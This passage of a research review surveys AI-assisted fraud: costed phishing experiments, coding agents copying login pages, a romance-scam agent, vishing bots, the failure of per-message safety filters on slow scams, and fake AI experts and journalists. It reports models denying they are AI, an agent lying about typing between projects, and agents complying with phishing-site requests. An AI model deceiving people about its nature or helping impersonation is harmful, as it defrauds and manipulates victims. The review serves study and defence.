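The tailored emails clearly beat the scam email, even with so few people. The evidence on how automation compares with experts is much weaker. Their rates are nearly identical, but the 95% interval for the difference extends about 28 percentage points either way, so the tool could be much worse or much better than the experts. The paper calls the two "on par", which describes only this sample. Twenty-five people are also too few to show whether human help is worthwhile. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails in the group with human help, mostly by a word or two.

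The human experts were also a weaker comparison than their name suggests, because they sent everyone the same email and changed only the name. It invited people to join a research project broad enough to suit any discipline. The German researcher wrote 100 different emails. That may explain why people easily beat the machine in that study but only matched it in Heiding and colleagues' study, though the newer and larger models in Heiding and colleagues' tool must also have helped. A formatting accident makes the result harder to interpret, because in 11 of the 24 expert emails the link extended over a large block of the text. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

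The click rates were probably high partly because the volunteers were expecting an email about their own field, whereas staff at TU Braunschweig were expecting phishing. The volunteers had signed up through flyers and mailing lists at universities, in return for a $5 gift card or a donation, and the team had told them to expect "targeted marketing emails" based on what they had said about themselves. Even the scam email had a click rate of 12%, about three times that of the generic emails in Germany, which suggests that these expectations matter. That comparison is shaky, though, because the 12% represents only three clicks. The better models and better starting information probably also raised the rates.

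Company staff who get test emails year-round click less than either group. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports a click rate of 2.78% for emails by the firm's AI agent and 2.25% for those by its human specialists. The agent sent 70,000 emails. Hoxhunt has an interest in the result because it sells phishing training that includes this agent. The 55% improvement it claims for AI is relative to the specialists. AI was 31% less effective than they were in 2023 and 24% more effective in 2025, and the firm added the two figures. The agent's own click rate was slightly below the 2.9% that a much simpler system got in 2023, while the specialists' rate had fallen by almost half.

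Click rates for roughly the same technique range from 3% to 54%, but in both studies that included a generic message, automatically tailored messages got more clicks.

### What a click costs

The German system produced 4,010 emails for about $120, or three cents each. Of that, $100 went on renting a graphics processor and $20 on web searches. The 100 hand-written emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes, and the cost of that time depends heavily on the wage assumed. Heiding and colleagues use two wages in their own calculations, $34.55 an hour, the American average in January 2024, and $2.25 an hour, their estimate of the world average.

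At the American wage, the hand-written emails cost $403 in labour, or $16.80 for each of the 24 clicks. The 3,310 automated emails cost $99 at three cents each, or 30 cents for each of the 330 clicks. The table also includes an option between these two, in which a person spends one minute checking each automated email, about as long as a check took in the smaller study. The calculation assumes that checking doesn't change the click rate.

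| Method | Cost per email | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | $0.03 | $0.30 |
| Automated, checked at $2.25 an hour | $0.07 | $0.68 |
| Automated, checked at $34.55 an hour | $0.61 | $6.08 |
| By hand at $2.25 an hour | $0.26 | $1.09 |
| By hand at $34.55 an hour | $4.03 | $16.80 |

Automation makes each click on a phishing link 56 times cheaper for a fraudster who would otherwise pay American wages, but less than four times cheaper for one who would pay the world average. Gangs that use very cheap or forced labour gain less from it. Paying a person the American wage to spend one minute checking what the software wrote raises the cost of a click twentyfold, so fraudsters have a strong reason to send the emails unchecked.

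Seven minutes per email may be too low for careful work. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per target when they did their tool's work by hand. At that rate, each click from a human-written email would cost almost five times as much, assuming the extra time brought no extra clicks. They estimate that building the automated system takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. The saving per click recovers that cost after roughly 10,000 emails at the American wage, or about 200,000 at the world-average wage, though fewer if the engineer is also paid less. Sending domains add about a cent per email by their estimate, because filters begin to block a domain after about a hundred messages.

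More has to happen after a click before a victim loses money. The visitor has to type in a password or pay. A stolen password has to work, and a second login step, such as a code on the owner's phone, may still stop the thief. Someone then has to turn the access into cash. In some frauds, the scammer and the victim talk for weeks between the first click and the first payment.

How many clicks end in a payoff is something nobody has measured well. Heiding and colleagues borrowed a figure from marketing, the share of visitors to commercial websites who do what the seller hopes. It ranges from 0.6% for property to 7.9% for food and drink, with a median of 2.35%. They assumed $136 per successful fraud, so a click would be worth

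0.6% × $136 = $0.82 at the low rate, $3.20 at the median and $10.74 at the high one.

At 30 cents a click, automated emails make money at all three rates in the table, before the cost of building the system. Hand-written emails lose money at all three if the writer earns an American wage. If the writer earns $2.25 an hour, they lose a little at the low rate and make money at the other two. The paper's claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on the same borrowed rates, which come from shoppers, a doubtful stand-in for fraud victims. People who have fallen for an email might be easier to fool again than an ordinary visitor, or they might notice the odd web address and leave. The ranking of the methods holds under a wide range of assumptions, but the dollar amounts change with them.

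### Which details convince

A survey from September 2026 found that more facts make a better phishing email, although the German result had suggested they might make it worse. The survey's conditions help to explain both results. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers for their name, employer, job title and duties, a colleague's first name, and a project they shared with that colleague. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each worker, two at each of four levels of detail. The first level used only the employer. The second added the worker's name and job title, the third added duties, and the fourth added the colleague and the project. The workers knew that every email was simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was on a scale from 0 to 100 and said what they would do with it.

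| Details used | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Name and job title added | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Duties added | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Colleague and project added | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The odds of someone saying they would click were 2.3 times as high at the last level as at the first, while the differences between the two middle levels and the first could be due to chance. Emails in which a named stranger mentioned the real colleague did best, with 47.3% of people saying they would open the link, compared with 31.0% for emails from a department. But every email that mentioned the colleague also contained all the other details, so the higher rate can't be attributed to the colleague's name alone. The model never posed as the colleague, although its instructions didn't rule that out. This may be because of its safety training, or because the instructions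 didn't suggest it.

The workers' explanations are more useful than the averages. Two thirds of the comments on how well an email fitted the worker's job were positive. Most of the negative ones were about wrong or vague details. One email told a worker to bring lesson plans, which the worker never wrote. Another claimed to come from an events team that the workplace didn't have. GPT-4o invented these details around accurate facts. The research couldn't have been at fault, because the workers had supplied the facts themselves.

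The wrong channel made workers suspicious even more reliably. Of 62 comments on the channel, 58 were negative, typically because a real request would have come through Microsoft Teams or by phone. What the email asked for also raised suspicion more often than it reassured, especially if it involved passwords. Workers were split almost evenly on urgency, a classic warning sign in training courses, and some took a deadline as proof that the matter was real.

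This partly explains the difference between the survey and the field test. Francia and colleagues gave the model a handful of true facts and told it to use all of them. The German system had to choose from web search results, which were mostly public information about people's careers. Staff pages rarely give a colleague's name together with a current project, but work mailboxes are full of such details. An attacker who has broken into one account at a company, or hijacked an agent with access to that account, would have plenty of them.

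More detail also made people who wouldn't open the link less likely to report the email. The share who would report it fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. The drop in reporting could matter more than a few extra clicks, since one report can warn a whole company. However, the survey allowed only one answer, so a worker who would both report and delete the email had to choose.

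The 37% of all answers that favoured opening the link shouldn't be compared with click rates from the field. Participants had no inbox or working link, and people who know an email is fake risk nothing by saying they would open the link. The survey also included no genuine emails, so it can't show whether detail makes phishing harder to tell from ordinary work email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which tests emails based on people's public social media posts, handles this better by showing each participant three phishing emails and two harmless ones, but it also asks for ratings instead of counting clicks.

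### The page behind the link

Most spear phishing needs a website to send victims to, usually a copy of a login page they know. Making one used to take some programming skill. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Bissyande (2026) tested whether coding agents can make these copies for someone who can't program. They gave each model a picture of a real website and asked for a copy in five differently worded requests, all with a harmless cover story. The agent could create files and run commands without asking permission. An attempt counted as a success if the resulting site started without errors on the researchers' computer.

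The paper mentions 40 models but lists results for 37. Nine produced a working site in all five attempts, including models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen series. Sixteen never did. Many models instead wrote code in the chat window without creating the files, or described how to build such a site. From the logs, the researchers concluded that only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 stopped because they had classified the request as dangerous, though an earlier passage in the paper says that no model refused. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time.

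A copied site that runs may still not fool anyone. Malloy and Bissyande measured likeness by comparing screenshots of the copies with the original, pixel by pixel. They rescaled the scores to give the best model 100% and the worst 0%, so a score of 100% means only that no other model came closer. Four OpenAI models scored between 54% and 100%, and every other model that produced a working site scored 31% or less. Pixel comparison is also a crude guide to what a hurried employee would notice, because a copy with the right logo and a slightly shifted login box could score badly and still fool them.

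The researchers published the code of these sites but ran them only on their own computer and did not try them on anyone. A working attack would also need a web address that looks right and a way to store what people type. But the tests suggest that building the page is no longer much of an obstacle for a beginner, because the agents that succeeded needed no help with the code and their models worked for about 15 minutes at most.

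## Drawing out sensitive information in conversation

The sender of a phishing email usually makes the request in the first message and seldom learns why the recipient did or didn't open the link. In a conversation, the sender can delay the request, starting with messages that ask for nothing worth refusing and then asking for a little more each time. The sender also learns from the replies. If the recipient mentions a recent divorce, sympathy might work, and if they ask for a callback number, the sender knows to fake one.

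### Outreach, emotion and money

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) divides scams into three stages: the ping (outreach), the zing (emotion) and the sting (taking the money). Its examples come from a Cambodian network whose ChatGPT accounts the company banned. For the ping, the scammers generated and translated chats on WhatsApp and Telegram. The zing included romantic language, promises of guaranteed returns and instructions to keep the conversation secret. In the sting, the scammers demanded a deposit to unlock a reward, or a fine for a crime the victim hadn't committed, and then a screenshot of the transfer.

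A caller posing as a police officer can get through all three stages in a few minutes, using fear instead of affection. In romance-baiting, the middle stage takes weeks, and much of the sensitive information comes out before anyone asks for money. A trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, after which the team decided whether to continue. Anyone making friends might ask most of these questions.

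During the sting, the scammers keep increasing their requests. They show victims invented profits and often let them withdraw a little real money before pressing them to invest more.

In scam compounds, some people build trust with victims and others carry out the sting, when the victim is asked for money. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes a trafficked worker in Myanmar who had four days to win over each victim and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. The syndicates that Gressel and colleagues studied leave the sting to senior staff, because a clumsy request can waste weeks of work. An AI agent would therefore replace people mainly in the two stages before the sting.

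### What the agent has to keep up

Gressel and colleagues built an agent for the middle stage, and it needed a good deal of software around the language model. The model itself has no record of the previous day's chat, so each morning the software assembled a text with the persona's life story, the day's aims, a summary of every earlier day and the last 20 messages. The agent still made mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself again. It apologised for being forgetful, and participants readily accepted the excuse.

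A believable persona also needs human habits. By default, a model replies immediately, at length and in perfect prose, so the software split up its replies, delayed them and kept the agent offline overnight. A model also never writes first, so after a long silence the software used a model to judge whether the participant had signed off for the day or might welcome a message.

The researchers had fixed the agent's one request for the seventh day, so it did not have to work out when to ask for a favour. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that had to keep asking for personal details throughout a conversation, and some did it badly. Those that used a small Mistral model typically asked in the first two or three exchanges, then drifted into answering the user's questions instead. The largest Llama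 model kept asking but requested several things at once, and one participant complained that "most people just ask one question at a time."

Doubt was less of an obstacle for the romance agent. When one participant asked whether AI was writing the replies, the agent said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. Gressel and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to pose as human, then asked each model five questions that a suspicious person might ask, repeating each question 20 times. The models did not admit to being AI in any of the 300 answers.

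### Seven days with two partners

Gressel and colleagues tested whether such an agent could win trust. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was the agent, and the other was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was a machine. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished.

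Participants trusted the agent more overall, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in fewer than one study in 100 (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest in emotional trust and felt connection. The agent also scored higher on reliability, but that difference was small enough to be chance. Participants sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

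On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% and the human with 18%, which would be about 10 and 4 of the 22 volunteers. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 3% to 18% of the time, depending on how many agreed to both partners' requests. The agent also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and they used different pretexts, which may explain part of the difference.

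The human partners lacked the experience of real scammers and weren't working under threat, as many scammers are. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so the study can't measure how many strangers would have answered a first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, which is plausible, but the clues may also have been easy to spot for anyone with a reason to look.

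Gangs would also have to find such an agent worth the money. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. But *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) found that moderately sized open-source models, which a gang could run itself, cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% in a simulated online environment. Very small models couldn't run a scam independently. The safeguards of frontier models held, an improvement on the older commercial models, but a gang could use a mid-sized open-source model instead.

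### True answers and false ones

Zhan and colleagues measured what people revealed about themselves, whereas the romance experiment measured trust and whether people granted one favour. Their 502 participants knew they were talking to a chatbot but not that the study was about personal information. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an ordinary chatbot or one of three designed to draw out personal information. The first of the three asked openly, the second gave a useful answer before asking, and the third offered sympathy, stories about other people and reassurance.

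More than 90% of the people who talked to a chatbot that tried to draw out personal details disclosed some, compared with 24% of those who got a form asking for them. They mostly gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income.

According to the paper's abstract, the sympathetic approach was the most effective. The other two prying chatbots collected more details, but more of those details were false. The researchers could prove that 40 participants had given false information: 17 to the chatbot that answered first, 16 to the one that asked openly, 4 to the sympathetic one and 3 to the ordinary one. A few true answers are more useful than many false ones to a fraudster who needs, for example, a date of birth that will pass a bank's checks. Participants also rated the sympathetic chatbot about as trustworthy as the ordinary one.

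### On the telephone

People gave sensitive information to strangers on the phone long before language models could hold a phone conversation. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, researchers ran ten telephone phishing experiments on 3,000 university members without warning them. Faking the caller ID significantly affected whether people revealed their social security number.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built ViKing, a vishing (voice phishing) bot that connected GPT-4 Turbo to speech recognition, a synthetic voice and a phone line. They paid 240 people to play the secretary of an invented company and gave them invented facts about it. Each participant took three calls, one of them malicious. In that call, the bot posed as the head of a partner firm to get the chief executive's direct number, as human resources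 to get the secretary's social security number, or as IT support to get a login.

Overall, 124 participants (52%) gave up the information. The table breaks this down by the warning they received, using the study's counts of failed calls.

| Warning beforehand | Chief executive's number | Social security number | Username and password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
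| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Warning with examples of sensitive information | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Stronger warning that mentioned past phone attacks | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The general warning protected passwords much better than the phone number. Most people withheld the number only after the researchers listed direct phone numbers among their examples. The figures are rough, with only 20 people in each group, but a fall from 17 to 8 is unlikely to be due to chance. People seem to know that passwords are secret but may need to be told that a colleague's number is too.

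Real secretaries might behave differently, since role-players lose nothing by giving away an invented password. The bot also made mistakes that a human caller probably wouldn't. When one participant asked whether it knew the chief executive's name, it made one up, and the participant ended the call. It once introduced itself with the participant's name, and it interrupted people who were spelling out a password. Another 48 people offered to transfer the call or asked for an email, without refusing or complying, and the bot hung up.

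After learning that the callers were bots, 82% of participants said they had suspected this immediately or within a few exchanges. Hindsight may have inflated that figure, but the bots evidently didn't need to sound human to succeed. Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of a successful call at between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on the warning participants had received.

ViKing only collected information. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an agent could also use it during the call. A researcher played a gullible victim, so the experiment didn't test persuasion. The agent, built on GPT-4o, asked for login details and codes and entered them on real websites. It succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts. The one successful bank transfer took 26 actions and about three minutes. Many of the failures in other scams came from misheard usernames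 or passwords. The experiment showed that an agent can talk and operate a website in the same call, which matters because login codes soon expire.

The largest later study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), had many more participants. It gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call, so they could not question the caller, and they had nothing to lose. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% for the scam about a relative in distress. How persuasive they found the caller predicted their answers better than anything else the researchers measured.

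AI voices have also improved since ViKing. In a small listening test in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people did worse than chance at telling AI callers from human ones. They often took hesitations and audible breathing as signs of a human, and mistook flat or very clean human recordings for AI.

### Which secrets the experiments measured

These results don't add up to one rate at which people give away secrets, because the experiments asked for different things.

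| Kind of information | Possible use | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and codes | Getting into an account | Invented passwords (Figueiredo and colleagues); login details and codes from a cooperative researcher (Fang and colleagues) |
| Identity data | Passing identity checks | Invented social security numbers (Figueiredo and colleagues); participants' own ages, countries and jobs, some of them false (Zhan and colleagues) |
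| Workplace facts | Making the next approach more convincing | An invented direct phone number (Figueiredo and colleagues) |
| Intimate disclosures | Deepening trust, or blackmail | Some health details (Zhan and colleagues); trust, but not disclosures (Gressel and colleagues) |

There is the least evidence on intimate disclosures, although weeks of friendly conversation are most likely to produce them. Workplace facts are probably the easiest to get, since a bot can pose as a courier or a reporter, who would have ordinary reasons to ask for them.

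### When every message is harmless

The safety filters that missed romance-baiting judged each friendly message separately. Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, and human experts checked 40% of the conversations for realism. The researchers then ran three companies' filters on every message and counted a conversation as flagged if any of its messages set off the filter.

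Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of fake tax demands and 75.6% of online shopping scams, where the threats and requests for money are explicit. It flagged no romance-baiting for the right reason. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance conversations, but every flag was a false alarm, such as classing an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

A stricter filter would flag more innocent messages. These conversations had at least 30 turns a day, or 210 in a week. A filter that flags one innocent message in 1,000 would flag about 19% of innocent conversations of that length.

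A better detector would combine evidence across messages. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 new online friendships is a scam, and that four events are each five times as common in scams as in real friendships: a question about savings, a move to an encrypted app, a request for secrecy and an investment tip. Any one of them raises the chance of a scam to only about 0.5%. If each adds independent evidence, all four together multiply the odds by 625 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5) and raise the chance to about 38%. The true rise would be smaller because real warning signs overlap, but a filter that checks each message separately can't combine them.

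Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, had models play both scammer and victim in 18,648 conversations and found recurring patterns of escalation. The scammer reached its goal in only about 4% to 5% of the conversations, and many ended in stalemate. The researchers warn that this rate doesn't measure the danger to people. The victims were models whose instructions described a potentially suspicious situation, and no conversation ran longer than ten turns, far too few for a romance scam.

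Several projects try to judge whole conversations. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) notes that existing detectors often miss attempts in which the attacker has built trust but not yet obtained anything sensitive. Its detector uses separate agents to analyse the victim's traits and the attacker's tactics, and outperformed existing ones. Training such systems requires examples of complete scams, which are hard to get. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026), on phishing by text message, therefore uses artificial conversations, including 1,934 romance scams. A detector trained on these may learn to recognise scams written by models but still miss those written by gangs. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tests a warning that shows people, while they are still on the phone, what the scammer is predicted to say next.

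Even a good detector needs access to the conversation. Scammers move promising targets from dating sites to encrypted apps early on, so the site has only the first messages. If a person takes over from the agent to ask for money, the company that supplies the agent's model may have the weeks of friendly chat but not the request. The victim's phone may hold nearly the whole conversation, but software there would have to read everyone's private messages to find the few scams.

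## Posing as institutions, public figures and ordinary people

An impersonation scam works only if the victim believes the sender is someone else, such as a friend, a police officer or a colleague. A fraudster can build the false identity from up to four layers: the name claimed in the text, the writing style, the account or domain that sends the message, and supporting evidence such as websites, profiles and other accounts used to vouch for the sender. The table uses an email from a bank or a friend as its example.

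| Layer | What the recipient sees | What a language model supplies alone | What takes tools, money or stolen access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The bank's or friend's name in the signature | All of it | Nothing |
| Style | The bank's formal tone, or the friend's jokes | The style of institutions and famous people | Samples of a private person's writing |
| Account | An address, phone number or profile | At most a suggestion for a plausible address | Registering a domain, opening or stealing an account, faking a caller ID |
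| Supporting evidence | A website, a staff page, a photo, other accounts | The text for the pages | Publishing the pages, getting the pictures, running the other accounts |

*Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that models would be able to imitate anyone's style after extra training on that person's writing. An agent with access to someone's mailbox can imitate them more easily, because its software can add a few of their old emails to the text the model processes.

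Someone using a chatbot to impersonate another person or an institution has to set up the account and supporting evidence themselves, but an agent with a browser can do part of that work. In a UK government test, an agent made fake accounts, and the coding agents that Malloy and Bissyande tested could copy a website from a picture. Sender authentication checks only the account, so anyone who registers a new domain can pass the check for that domain and sign the message with any name.

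### Authority and affection

Fraudsters pose as banks, police forces and employers because people are used to doing what these institutions ask, often in a hurry. A bank can plausibly ask a customer to confirm details, the police can threaten, and an employer can tell a clerk to pay an invoice. The name and official tone are easy to copy, but a convincing sender address is harder to get, because the institution owns its real domain and customers may recognise it. A fraudster has to register a similar domain, break into a real account or switch to the telephone. The real institution can also deny the message, so a customer who rings the number on the back of a bank card may uncover the fraud in minutes.

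*Recipe Scammers Are Using an AI-Generated Emily Blunt as a Slop Puppet* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes scammers who invent chefs and home cooks to promote recipes, including one who is an AI-generated copy of the actress Emily Blunt. Blunt has no special authority on cooking, so the scammers presumably chose her because people recognize and like her.

Someone who impersonates an official gains the authority of the office, and sometimes a voice that voters recognise. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of homes got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) traced the calls to a Texas company, Life Corporation, and a man named Walter Monk. Steven Kramer, who had worked for one of Biden's challengers, admitted creating them. New England Public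 Media (2025) reported that he told jurors he had meant the calls as a warning about AI, and that the jury acquitted him. The calls only played a recorded message, so they didn't need an agent.

### What web access added in 2024

*When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024) measured how much web access helps a model collect personal data, write posts in someone else's name and write phishing emails. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all long outdated. Each was tested in up to three versions: alone, with web search, and with search plus the ability to open pages and follow links.

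In the first test, the researchers gave the models only the names of ten leading universities and asked for the computer science professors' contact details. Without tools, Claude listed 1,384 names, but only 795 were correct. The browsing version of GPT-4o correctly named 570 professors and found email addresses for 95.9% of them, office addresses for 91.2% and phone numbers for 71.4%. Gemini refused the task. The paper's abstract calls the 95.9% "precision", but the researchers asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any answer was right. An attacker who asked once would probably do somewhat worse.

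The second test came closest to impersonating a public figure. The models wrote social media posts in the names of 50 of these professors, knowing only each professor's name, university and the opinion to promote. One opinion was a harmless recommendation to do research on AI. The other was that language models are highly secure against misuse, which few experts would endorse. The table shows how often a majority of three models judged that the professor seemed to have written the post.

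| Model and opinion | Alone | With search | With search and browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AI research | 75.5% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o, secure models | 40.8% | 61.2% | 73.5% |
| Claude, AI research | 65.3% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude, secure models | 6.1% | 40.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini, AI research | 22.0% | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini, secure models | 6.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Web access helped most with the doubtful opinion, where a post needed convincing personal detail to make up for an unlikely message. On the harmless opinion, GPT-4o fooled the judges three times out of four without looking anything up, since a post that almost any computer science professor could have written was often enough.

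The model judges agreed with human reviewers on more than 90% of the posts. But the researchers had no genuine posts by these professors on the same subjects, so neither the models nor the reviewers had to tell real posts from fake ones. Nobody published the posts, and the test covered only the name and the style. A reader on social media would also see which account had posted.

In the third test, 60 people, 33 of them academic researchers, gave the team their email addresses, and the models wrote seven phishing emails for each person. Participants read the emails in a survey, not in their inboxes, and said what they would do. For a general email by Claude with web search, 16 of the 60 (27%) said they would click the link. That number was 20 (33%) when the email asked them to update login details, and 28 (47%) when Claude had to choose a sender from outside the participant's own organisation.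 The abstract mistakenly presents this last click rate, 46.67%, as an increase in the click rate.

Kim and colleagues think the outside sender did better because people know their own organisation's domain and can spot a wrong one. Participants' reasons for suspicion support this, since they cited the sender's details most often (62.3%), ahead of the email's purpose (39.7%). But changing the sender probably changed the story too, because strangers and colleagues write about different things. If Kim and colleagues are right, posing as the victim's employer is harder than posing as an organisation the victim barely knows.

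### Experts nobody can ring up

An invented professional appears to have credentials, and no real person exists to complain that their name was misused. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times within months, giving advice on sunlight, home offices and retirement in publications including Forbes, Vice and Glamour. Waugh found no trace of her practice (*Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, 2026). Her Facebook and LinkedIn profiles led back to Davincified, a website selling paint-by-numbers kits, which presented her as its expert in residence.

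At first the supporting evidence was circular, because the seller's own page was the only source for everything else. But each article that quoted her gave the next journalist a seemingly independent reason to trust her. Nobody answered Waugh's requests to verify her identity, and Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her. Waugh's analysis suggests that AI generated her photo and much of her output, but it doesn't establish whether an agent or a marketer with a chatbot answered the journalists. Two months earlier, Waugh (2026) had reported in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* on three other widely published experts, promoted by the PR industry, who appear not to exist.

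### The publicists of Movchan Agency

Invented people also contact journalists to offer somebody else's expertise. In July 2026 June Barton, an invented publicist from a firm called VectorGuideHQ, wrote to Maggie Harrison Dupré of the news site Futurism about a real wellness app, RiseGuide. Barton offered an interview with the app's founder and followed up when she got no answer. Her photo still had a watermark from a website that generates faces, and her firm's web address redirected to Movchan Agency, a British PR company. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found that Barton was one of a roster of invented publicists. Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports that there were more than a dozen, some with stock photos instead of generated faces.

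The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, did not deny the practice. She said that spam filters had begun to distrust the agency's own domain "a few months ago", so as a stopgap it bought "pre-warmed" domains, which already have a good sending reputation. According to Movchan, the vendor supplied the domains with mailboxes that had names and pictures attached.

This account explains the faces better than it explains the dates. The freelance journalist Ellen Chang found dozens of the agency's pitches in her inbox, including one from October 2025, about nine months before the exposure. That pitch proposed a meeting in Los Angeles with a founder who was attending a conference in Las Vegas. The agency also chose to write to journalists under these names, whoever picked them.

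RiseGuide's founder said he had not known about the practice. Dimitri Masin, head of another client, Gradient Labs, said the same and guessed that 70% of the unsolicited emails he gets come from AI-generated fake identities. Movchan promised it would not happen again. None of this establishes that an agent wrote or sent the pitches, since a person could have done both using the rented mailboxes.

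Tech.eu argues that no real person can be held responsible when an invented publicist's pitch contains false claims. In this case a real company was responsible, and a redirect from the vendor's domain led the reporter, Harrison Dupré, to it. Without that redirect, Harrison Dupré could still have asked RiseGuide who did its publicity, but a journalist who simply got a false story would have had little reason to look into who sent it.

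### The reporters of The Wire by Acutus

In another case, in April 2026, an invented journalist emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The journalist was called "Michael Chen" and supposedly worked for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The email already contained the article's full title, along with loaded questions, and Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reported that he found no trace of a reporter by that name at the site.

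The site had published 94 articles since late December 2025, without bylines or named editors. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, classed 69% of them as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. Detectors can be wrong, but Johnston also had evidence from the code the site sends to every visitor's browser. It contained parts of the editors' private interface, including a button to generate a draft and a field for questions the "AI interviewer" should ask. Another part was set up to display interviews "submitted by the agent".

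Records open to any visitor showed that people had done little checking of the articles. An automated review examined each article for problems such as inaccurate quotes. Typically, the first and last problems were resolved 44 seconds apart, and the site published the article 10 seconds later. The review had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site published all of them.

Real people answered the requests. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with what he took to be a group of independent journalists. Chen also contacted PauseAI, a campaign group the site has criticised. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that in February he asked the group to respond to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

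One article listed the clients of a consulting firm run by John Sherman, a critic of AI companies, and reported that Acutus had asked each one whether it would keep working with him. It said one client had "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him. A fake reporter can therefore harm someone by writing to their clients, without deceiving that person.

There is strong evidence that AI produced most of the articles and that the site's software included an interviewing agent. The evidence that this agent wrote to Calvin by itself is somewhat weaker, because a person could have pasted generated text into an email. Johnston thinks Chen is the agent, which fits the code and Chen's insistence on communicating in writing.

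Johnston's conclusions about who owns the site are more speculative. He found only four posts on X linking to it. Patrick Hynes, president of the PR firm Novus Public Affairs, had written one and shared another. Many of the site's articles suited Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes as a source. The chief executive of another client, the consulting firm Targeted Victory, co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund financed mainly by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm a16z. From this Johnston infers that the fund may be using the site. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial and got no answer from the company before publication. OpenAI and Leading the Future later distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), and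 by August the site had published nothing since the exposure.

The site had almost no readers, so it failed as propaganda, but it got an expert to talk at least once. It relied on the credibility of journalists, and Fuller had an ordinary reason to help because answering reporters is part of a professor's public role.

### An agent that writes as its user

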